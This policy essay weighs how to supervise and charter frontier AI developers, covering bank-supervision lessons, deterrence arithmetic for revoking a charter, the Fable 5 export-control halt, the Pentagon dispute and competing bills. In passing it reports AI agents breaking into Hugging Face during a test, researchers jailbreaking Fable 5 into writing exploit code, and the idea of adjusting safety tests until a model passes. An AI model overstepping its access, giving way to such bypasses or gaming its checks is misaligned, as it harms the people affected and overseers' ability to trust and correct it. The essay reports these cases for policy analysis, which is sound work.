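Where no agreed measure exists, a regulator can rely on officials who know the company well. The legal scholar Peter Wills makes this case in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He accepts that supervisors sometimes have a lot of power with little accountability, but argues that they often use it well. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of this work, identifies two parts of supervision: the power to obtain private information without opening a formal investigation, and discretion over how to respond. Supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, evaluate products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

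*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that officials should watch each company all the time and become experts on it. The officials could have desks at the company, as inspectors do at nuclear plants, but the essay treats this as optional. An official with constant access to documents and test results might learn more than one who works in the building without that access.

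This approach suits AI because methods change quickly and the evidence is often ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that, after its cybersecurity incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company did not use a formula to make that change. A supervisor could ask what evidence would have moved the rating to "moderate" and compare the answer with those of other developers.

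Developers could reasonably object that they would not know in advance what the law required. An official who disliked a company could find fault with almost anything it did. Requiring officials to give written reasons and letting companies appeal would reduce that danger, but would slow the supervisor down.

### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology start-ups, was under continuous supervision but still collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had invested much of their money in long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its official capital ratios stayed comfortably above the required minimums because the rules didn't require it to count most of those losses. By the end of 2022, the losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as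 much as its shareholders' equity.

Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's own conduct that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They also spent months preparing an enforcement action over the bank's management, but the bank failed before they finished.

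When a risk model showed that Silicon Valley Bank had too much interest rate risk, the bank's managers changed the model's assumption about how long depositors would stay. The modeled risk fell, but the bank still owned the same bonds. It also had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. An AI developer could similarly adjust a safety test until its AI model passed, or leave a safety post empty while it prepared a release.

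Barr's review blamed managers first, but it also found that supervisors had come under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. The Open Banker opinion piece *Good Intentions — Bad Results* draws a different lesson from the same review, arguing that supervisors had overloaded banks and themselves with committees and checklists and so missed the real financial danger. Both explanations are plausible, because an examiner who writes too many findings can also fail to enforce enough of them.

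Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, notes that nearly everyone blamed supervision in considerable part for this failure and two others that spring, and warns that similar weaknesses might be more widespread. Failures give a biased picture of supervision, because it is confidential and the public rarely hears about a bank that examiners persuaded to change course. But the officials in this case had ample access and knew about many of the problems, so giving AI supervisors the same access would not be enough.

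Congress could make it harder for supervisors to delay. If a developer had not fixed a serious finding by the deadline, the law could automatically stop it from expanding the model's access or starting a larger training run. A supervisor could lift the restriction only by giving written reasons to an outside inspector. The supervisor would still judge what was dangerous, but would no longer have to build a new case before the restriction took effect.

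### Staff, pay and capture

A supervisor would need people who can tell a careful safety argument from a weak one. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay their best researchers many times that. Congress lets the main bank regulators set their own pay, and an AI regulator would need the same power. It still could not match the companies' salaries, but AISI has hired enough specialists to test their leading models, so some experts will evidently accept less money for public work.

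Supervisors need enough staff as well as talented staff. Barr's review found that the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3 percent from 2016 to 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. In 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent. Such cuts would especially hurt continuous supervision, because it depends on people who have spent years learning about one company.

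The same closeness can lead to capture, in which officials come to share the company's view of its risks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reported to the New York Fed that its examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised. Federal law now bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a job there for a year after leaving the agency. Few other employers would want AI supervisors' skills, so Congress might need a longer ban and should pay them for the time they lose. Assigning officials to a different company every few years would also help, and would let them compare how developers handle the same problem, though it would sacrifice some expertise.

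### Which duties to put in a charter now

Congress could already write firm conditions on the security of model weights, incident reporting, shutdown drills and the register of internal models. An examiner can show that a developer broke one of these conditions without first deciding whether its models are dangerous. The charter can also guarantee the safety officer's budget and access, and require the developer to admit outside testers on stated terms.

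The charter law should let the regulator choose the tests for alignment and require it to revise them at least once a year. The law should not require a particular score, because developers would train and adjust their models to reach it, and the score could become less informative each year. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes practices that are still developing and might later inform formal standards.

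For now, a supervisor should decide whether a developer may release a very capable model or connect one to its own systems. The law would have to assign the risk of uncertainty. A regulator required to prove that a model is dangerous would seldom succeed with today's tests, and a developer required to prove that it is safe might never succeed. A workable rule could require the developer to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model behaved badly, because outside experts can test safeguards directly by attacking them. The developer could then earn permission for wider use in stages, and the supervisor could withdraw that permission at any stage without affecting the charter.

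## Would the threat of revocation work on an AI developer?

A developer may gain more than it loses by breaking its charter, even if an examiner can prove the violation. The threat of revocation is supposed to prevent that, because a frontier developer would have an enormous amount to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But the executives of a company that large know it is hard to close.

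### Weighing the gain against the risk

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as a calculation. People compare what they would gain with the punishment, multiplied by their chance of suffering it. By this reasoning, a chartered company will comply if

gain from the breach < p × q × V

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, q is the chance that it revokes the charter after detecting it, and V is the charter value, the future profit the company would lose.

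For example, a developer with a charter worth $900 billion might have an even chance of being caught if it skips a safety test, and a 1 percent chance of losing its charter if caught. Its expected loss from skipping the test would be 0.5 × 0.01 × $900 billion, or $4.5 billion. The threat of revocation would not deter the developer if skipping the test let it beat a rival to market and earn an extra $10 billion. The chance of losing the charter if caught would have to exceed about 2.2 percent to deter it.

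That low threshold is the best argument for relying on charter value, because a company with so much to lose need only see a small chance of revocation. But large banks have kept their charters even after admitting serious crimes, so a developer could reasonably put q well below 1 percent. The $900 billion figure also overstates the loss, because a company that lost its charter could still sell its equipment and perhaps its foreign business. If a third of its value survived, q would have to exceed 3.3 percent.

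A penalty much smaller than revocation can deter just as well if officials are willing to use it. If half of violations are detected, a $25 billion fine that the regulator imposes in 80 percent of detected cases has an expected cost of $10 billion, the same as revocation in 2.2 percent of detected cases. More frequent inspections would raise the detection rate and strengthen every penalty.

Research on banks supports the idea that a valuable charter makes a company careful. Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, found that large American banking companies with more valuable charters held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing, a sign that lenders thought them safer. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of charters and encouraged banks to take more risk. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential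 Regulation* (2000), by Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz, models this effect mathematically and shows that even capital requirements can encourage risk-taking, because they reduce a bank's future profits and so give it less to lose.

These findings are only partly relevant to AI. A reckless bank can lose its charter by running out of capital, and regulators routinely close banks that do. A developer that skips a safety test will not go bankrupt as a result, so it loses its charter only if an official decides to revoke it. The research also suggests a conflict within Pramila Jayapal's framework, which aims to increase competition. More competition would make each charter less valuable, but it would also make it easier for the government to close any one company.

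### Growth, rivals and bankruptcy

As a developer grows, its charter becomes more valuable, but revocation becomes less likely because more hospitals, businesses and agencies depend on the developer. If V triples from $300 billion to $900 billion while q falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, the expected loss stays at $4.5 billion. The gain from a breach would probably grow with the company's sales, so the threat would become a weaker deterrent.

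A close race weakens the threat further. A developer that expects a rival to take most of its customers has less future profit to protect. If the first company to build a much more capable model could dominate the market, cutting corners might also gain a developer far more than $10 billion. With a gain of $300 billion and the original figures for p and V, q would have to exceed 67 percent. Some executives may also believe that the world will be safer if their own company wins, and a threat to profits would do little to deter them.

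Companies close to bankruptcy have the least to lose from revocation. Suppose a developer would be worth $50 billion if it survived but has only a 20 percent chance of surviving. Its charter is worth $10 billion today, so a 0.5 percent chance of revocation represents an expected loss of $50 million. A breach that raised its chance of survival to 30 percent would be worth $5 billion, a hundred times as much. An AI regulator should therefore monitor developers' finances and inspect the financially weakest developers more often.

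### Closing an AI company in practice

In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute over military work, which gave the country a small preview of a closure. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how agencies responded. Several blocked Anthropic's Claude models the same day. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that would ideally have come before the cutoff. The Pentagon, which had called Anthropic a security risk, gave its offices 180 days to remove the models.

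The ban also caused trouble for private companies. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban. Trade associations told the court that contractors had to redesign products that used Anthropic's models. A judge suspended the ban after four weeks, so nobody learned how a full transition would have gone.

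Revocation would affect all of a developer's customers at once. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters could switch in minutes, but a hospital would have to retest any software it had built on the developer's model. Rivals might not have enough computing power to serve them all. They could rent the closed company's data centers, but moving in would take time. Rivals would also hire many of its staff, who would bring their knowledge of how to build the model that had worried the regulator.

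The model weights would survive as well. In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might be less careful than the original owner. The people who had protected the weights from theft might already have left. Some copies would also be outside the company's control. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down models once they are running on Pentagon systems. An order to the developer alone would leave those copies working.

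### Suspension, compute caps and receivership

A regulator has several options short of simply closing a company:

| Measure | What it stops | What customers keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | All of the company's AI business | Nothing, after a transition period | Leaves the weights without a reliable keeper |
| Suspension | One model | The company's other models | Internal use may continue unless the order covers it |
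| Cap on training compute | Larger training runs | All existing models | Does nothing about a model that is already dangerous |
| Receivership with custody of the weights | Control by the owners and managers | Any model the receiver considers safe | Puts a powerful model in the government's hands |

Suspension suits a defect in one model, while a cap on training compute, like the asset cap on Wells Fargo, suits a company whose safety practices are falling behind its growth. A developer could still make progress under the cap by using its compute more efficiently, so the regulator would have to lower the cap from time to time.

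Receivership is the most promising way to carry out a revocation. The receiver would start by taking over the passwords and encryption keys that control access to the weights and finding every copy. It would keep the safe models running, pay key staff to stay, and give customers time to move. Then it could sell the safe parts of the business and store the dangerous weights securely offline, where investigators could still examine them.

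Bank receivers often do similar work over a weekend, but they deal with familiar items such as loans and deposits. An AI receiver would need specialists on call who already knew the company's systems. Congress would also have to decide who gets the money from the sale. If shareholders kept all of it, losing the charter would cost them much less, which would weaken the threat. The law could let the government collect fines from the proceeds first. It should also require the receiver to put safety ahead of the sale price, because a receiver's usual duty is to recover as much money as possible.

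### Foreign and openly released models

If an American developer were shut down, some of its customers would turn to foreign models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) urges Congress to bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models that have not met domestic safety rules. A determined individual could still get around the ban, but Thomas expects it to work better on business customers, who account for most use and much of the risk.

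Openly released models are harder to control, because revoking the developer's charter would block future releases but wouldn't recall models already released. Thomas would make companies responsible for the open models they run and allow them to use only those that a federal agency had tested and registered. These rules would constrain a hospital or a bank, but not a criminal running a model on a few rented chips.

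These alternatives reduce the safety benefit of closing a company and give the company an argument for staying open. A developer facing revocation would surely warn that its customers would switch to Chinese models with weaker safeguards. The warning would often be self-serving, but officials could not dismiss it, and they would have one more reason to choose a milder penalty.

### The Fable 5 restrictions

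In June 2026 the government showed that it could halt a leading model within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On the afternoon of June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

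Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern turned out to be based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the restrictions ended. The company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts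 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the controls could return if Anthropic broke its commitments, Noqta reported.

The episode is strong evidence that officials will use suspension, but they have never shown that they will use revocation against a large company. The public could also bear the suspension, because Anthropic's older models kept working. Anthropic had good reason to settle quickly because it had just filed to sell shares to the public, and Fortune noted that investors would worry that the government could turn off its models at will.

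It is much less clear that the halt made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic wanted its product back on the market, so this is not neutral evidence, but if the finding is right, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Halting a model protects people most when that model can do something dangerous that no other available model can.

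The government then asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, and got approval for a general release in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress points out that a June 2 executive order had expressly declined to create mandatory licensing. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified, but objects to the lack of published rules, which would let a president approve a friendly company's model and hold back a competitor's.

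Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Without such a process, a developer may learn to please officials rather than make its models safer.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government can use such powers for other purposes. The company had long barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from sensitive military work, or to invoke emergency powers to force it to supply the technology.

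Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On February 27 Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's actions, which rested on two different laws. The law before the Northern District of California covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet that definition and that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it offered no evidence that the company could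 do so and later dropped the argument. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

In September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld a parallel designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), under a broader law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. He concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

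The Pentagon is entitled to choose its suppliers and has a fair interest in tools that do what its commanders expect, but it could have met that interest by buying from another company, as Amodei had offered to help it do. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one.

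A charter would give the government far more power than the Pentagon used here, because it would also cover a developer's private customers. The president could also dismiss the officials in charge of charters. Political use of that power would be unfair to developers and would weaken the charter as a safety measure. A company is deterred only by the additional risk that a breach creates. If a developer that had angered the president faced a 1 percent chance of closure whether or not it followed the safety rules, the threat would give it no reason to follow them. Congress should therefore limit revocation to listed safety breaches and state that refusing a government contract is not one of them.

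### Legal limits on revocation

The Constitution and federal statutes would give a developer several ways to resist revocation. The first is the right to notice and a hearing. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to tell a company what it has done wrong and hear its answer before taking away something the company has a legal right to. Lin found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no such chance, although Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how Claude works. The D.C. Circuit applied a law that allows officials to act first when national security is urgent, and thought it was enough that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and heard its objections afterward.

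The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, counts a charter as a licence. Before an agency starts proceedings to revoke a licence, it must usually describe the violation in writing and let the holder correct it. The exceptions are willful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A developer that made an honest mistake could therefore often keep its charter by fixing the problem, which is reasonable but lowers q for a first breach.

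A developer could also delay revocation by going to court. Anthropic sued on March 9 and won a temporary order within three weeks, but Lin did not issue her full decision until late August. More than eight months after the designation, the parties were still waiting to learn whether the D.C. Circuit would rehear the other case. Revoking a charter would be a larger decision and would probably take longer. If our illustrative developer could delay it for three years and treated $1.20 in a year's time as worth $1 now, the $900 billion threat would be worth about $521 billion today. To deter the $10 billion breach, q would then have to exceed 3.8 percent instead of 2.2.

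Free speech law would complicate many cases, because AI executives often criticize the government. If a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a penalty, the government must prove that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Regulators could prove this more easily if they had recorded the safety breach before the company publicly criticized the government. Conditions on what a model may say about politics would be especially vulnerable to free speech challenges, and officials could use them to demand favorable answers.

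The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts have often refused to treat revocable permits as such property. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court denied compensation to a gun importer that had lost its import permits. Model weights, by contrast, are trade secrets, which the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) can be property. But Monsanto could not claim compensation for the disclosure of data it had submitted while the law allowed disclosure, because it had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides.

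Congress could follow that example by writing custody of the weights into every charter from the start. Developers would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court distinguished ordinary commerce in raisins from permission to sell dangerous chemicals, and a frontier model that can help attackers looks more like the chemicals. If the developers won anyway, a court would usually award them money later rather than order the weights returned. The claim would not delay a seizure much, but the possibility of having to pay compensation could make officials reluctant to attempt one.

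The delays these protections cause matter less if the regulator can quickly suspend a dangerous model while the company keeps its charter, because the developer could then fight revocation for years without keeping the model in use. Both courts in the Anthropic cases accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before a hearing, but they disagreed about whether this was one. Congress could let the regulator suspend a model immediately for two weeks, require it to give the developer its technical reasons the same day, and require a judge's approval for any extension. The Center for American Progress would add public disclosure and a possible override by Congress.

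## What a charter would add to audits, licences and self-regulation

Congress can let a regulator suspend a dangerous model without chartering the company that built it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would do so: the FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Google and, reportedly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favor an industry-run regulator instead. OpenAI has proposed federal testing without the power to block a release.

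None of these plans was law in early December 2026. On September 14, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, disagreed, telling Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*) that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me". Senate negotiators were then working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In late November, committees were still fighting over which of them should lead (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). Any bill not passed by early January will lapse.

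### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). They have since released a revision. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

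| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have begun training a model that uses more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register each year; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use |
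| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The verification organization judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier who expected a model to save many lives could therefore accept a substantial chance of such an incident.

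Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Verifiers would propose their own methods and could update them as models change. But each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, so it could look for a lenient one, as Countrywide did when it changed regulators. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Their main reason to be strict is that the Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that approved inadequate safeguards.

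A threat to revoke a verifier's licence is more believable than a threat to close a developer, because the verifier's clients could hire another, just as Arthur Andersen's clients moved to other accounting firms. But there may be only one or two qualified verifiers in the first few years, and the government would then hesitate to revoke a licence.

A developer that gets a bad assessment has 14 days to explain how it will respond. The verifier then gives an opinion on the answer, which the developer must pass on to the Commerce Department. The bill does not plainly require the developer to make the recommended changes, although regulations might.

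Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. If a breach earned a developer $10 billion, a single fine would take 27 years to cancel the gain. The Secretary of Commerce would also have much stronger emergency powers, and could halt the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The first order could last up to 45 days, during which the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could then issue renewable orders of 90 days each. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

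These orders would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not use export controls, as it did with Fable 5, unless it gave a different reason.

The bill's thresholds leave gaps, a mistake Congress also made when it taxed state banknotes but not deposits. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. A company that spent billions of dollars on training could also stay out of the large tier if it sold nothing.

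In July the sponsors wanted one national standard for disclosure, auditing and incident reports, to prevent what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte called a patchwork of state regulations. The bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers in those areas, but let them protect children and enforce their general laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws. That change makes the bill less appealing to developers.

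Outside audits may begin before any statute passes. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on what state safety laws have in common. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Large developers would commission yearly outside audits and report incidents such as unauthorized access to model weights, according to Tech Jack Solutions. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the plan, points out that the federal evaluator could not block a release.

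Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, sees that as a strength. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argues that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified information, would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. Evaluators might also be more candid if a bad result did not automatically stop a product worth billions of dollars. Public results could still alarm customers and Congress.

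A developer in a close race with competitors could ignore a failed federal test. The blueprint would also override state laws that cover the same risks, so a state could not step in if the developer released the model anyway. Congress should not give up state enforcement in exchange for a test that developers may disregard.

### Licensing each model

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies argued that self-regulation would probably not make frontier models safe. They suggested giving a supervisory authority the power to penalize developers, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one. They also warned that excessive regulation would be hard to avoid. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models and models for risky uses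 such as facial recognition.

Schiff's MONITOR Act revives the idea. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

A regulator could refuse a release more easily than it could revoke a charter, because a refusal blocks only one product, and no hospital or business depends on that product yet.

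Developers update their models frequently after release, so a law that required a licence for each release would have to define which updates need a new one. Covering every small change would delay security fixes, but if the law covered only major changes, a developer could turn an approved model into a much more capable one in several small steps. A release licence also wouldn't cover models the company never releases.

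### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier AI companies rather than individual models. The rules would cover companies based mainly on their spending on AI research and development, because training compute has become a less reliable sign of a model's abilities and total spending is harder to disguise. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would fall below the spending threshold.

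A company-wide duty covers much that a release licence misses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no release to license. An employee could steal model weights before the company had applied for approval. A release examiner might never learn that the company had ignored its safety staff, or that several models, each harmless alone, could do damage together.

Some safety decisions also concern customers rather than models. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI through an internal process since 2019, according to Gadinis, and that process once led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. A regulator responsible for the whole company could ask how such decisions are made and whether managers overrule them.

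The weakness of this approach is that a small company can sometimes produce a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training it on the outputs of a larger one. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by using computing power to identify frontier developers and spending to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. Congress could also require a licence to release any model with specified dangerous abilities, whoever built it.

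### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerages. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules for its more than 3,000 members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

Google proposed an AI version in June 2026 and called it a "FARO", according to Thomas, who had suggested a similar body in April. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in July. Under his plan, independent technical experts would examine models with federal oversight, and the industry would supply the money and computing power. Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised it, according to 杨 in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*.

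Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan that month. Bessent had reportedly helped draft it, and the new body would have answered to the SEC. In September Gadinis described a Treasury version in which the body would report to a Treasury official. A draft executive order circulated within the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

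An industry-funded body could pay specialists more than the government does and change its rules faster. If membership were compulsory, expulsion would end a company's right to operate, so this design comes closest to a charter. But an AI body would depend on a handful of large members for its budget, and those members would also decide whether their rivals could release products. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry ones, and an AI body would need at least that much protection.

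The legal position of an AI self-regulator modeled on FINRA would be uncertain too. WLF (2026), from a legal group that favors free markets, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it exercises government power through people the government did not properly appoint. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the case. An AI body would therefore need close government supervision to survive in court. Because the president could direct the supervisors, the body would be less independent of politics than its private ownership suggests.

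Gadinis proposes a narrower reform, in which an independent board writes safety standards for outside auditors to apply. The international accounting standards board began in 1973 as a group of professional bodies. It became independent of the industry in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognize its rules, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. A similar board would help AI auditors, who have no agreed standard to apply. But accounting standards work because governments punish companies that ignore them, so an AI board would also need an enforcer.

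### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would transfer half the stock of large AI companies to a public fund. He also wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place, according to Gadinis. The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for nationalization. None of these proposals has become law.

A government that controlled a developer could stop an unsafe project without proving that anyone had broken a rule. But it would also profit from releasing products quickly, and nobody outside the government would supervise it. A president could use the models for surveillance or propaganda more easily than if private companies owned them. The government would normally have to pay for what it took, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars for a single developer. Shares in a public fund could spread the profits of AI more widely, but they would not by themselves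 make a model safer.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who must join | Who sets the duties | Who checks | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Congress and the Commerce Department; developers write their own frameworks | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Suspension of a model, with prison for willfully defying the order |
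| OpenAI's blueprint | Large frontier developers | Congress, building on state laws | CAISI and outside auditors | Evaluators cannot block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Developers releasing advanced models | Congress and a new Commerce Department regulator | The regulator | Refusal of a release |
| Company-based regulation | Companies that spend heavily on AI research | Congress or an agency | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
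| FINRA-style body | Frontier developers, if membership is compulsory | The industry body, under federal oversight | The industry body | Expulsion |
| Public ownership | Companies whose stock the government takes | The government, if it has control | Directors it appoints | Dismissal of managers |
| Jayapal's charter | Every AI company | Congress and the Charter Authority | The Authority and certified nonprofits | Closure, with criminal penalties for executives |

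### What only a charter supplies

Pramila Jayapal's plan is the only one of these designs that would limit a developer's other businesses, reserve seats on its board and make its right to operate depend on a charter. Congress has imposed the first two kinds of rule without requiring a federal charter. In 1906 it barred railroads, including those chartered by states, from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Since 2002 it has required companies listed on stock exchanges to have audit committees of independent directors. An ordinary statute could likewise separate AI models from cloud computing or put a safety specialist on each developer's board.

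Congress could also impose most of the safety duties without a charter, through an ordinary law that punishes violations with fines or a cap on training compute. The law could even provide for a receiver to secure a developer's weights after a grave safety breach. The Dodd-Frank Act already lets the government take over and wind up a large failing financial company that has no federal charter.

A charter would require a company to persuade a regulator that it is competent and honest enough to train and sell models before it does so. Under an ordinary statute, a company may train and sell models until the government proves that it has broken a rule or that a particular model is dangerous. The charter requirement would matter most for new developers, because a regulator can turn away an applicant with no customers much more easily than it can close an established company.

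A charter would also let the regulator judge a developer's whole record. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply to particular models and require an imminent risk. A developer could break its framework every year, pay the fines and replace each suspended model without the regulator ever deciding whether it should remain in the business. A charter hearing could address that pattern, though large banks' experience suggests the developer would probably keep its charter.

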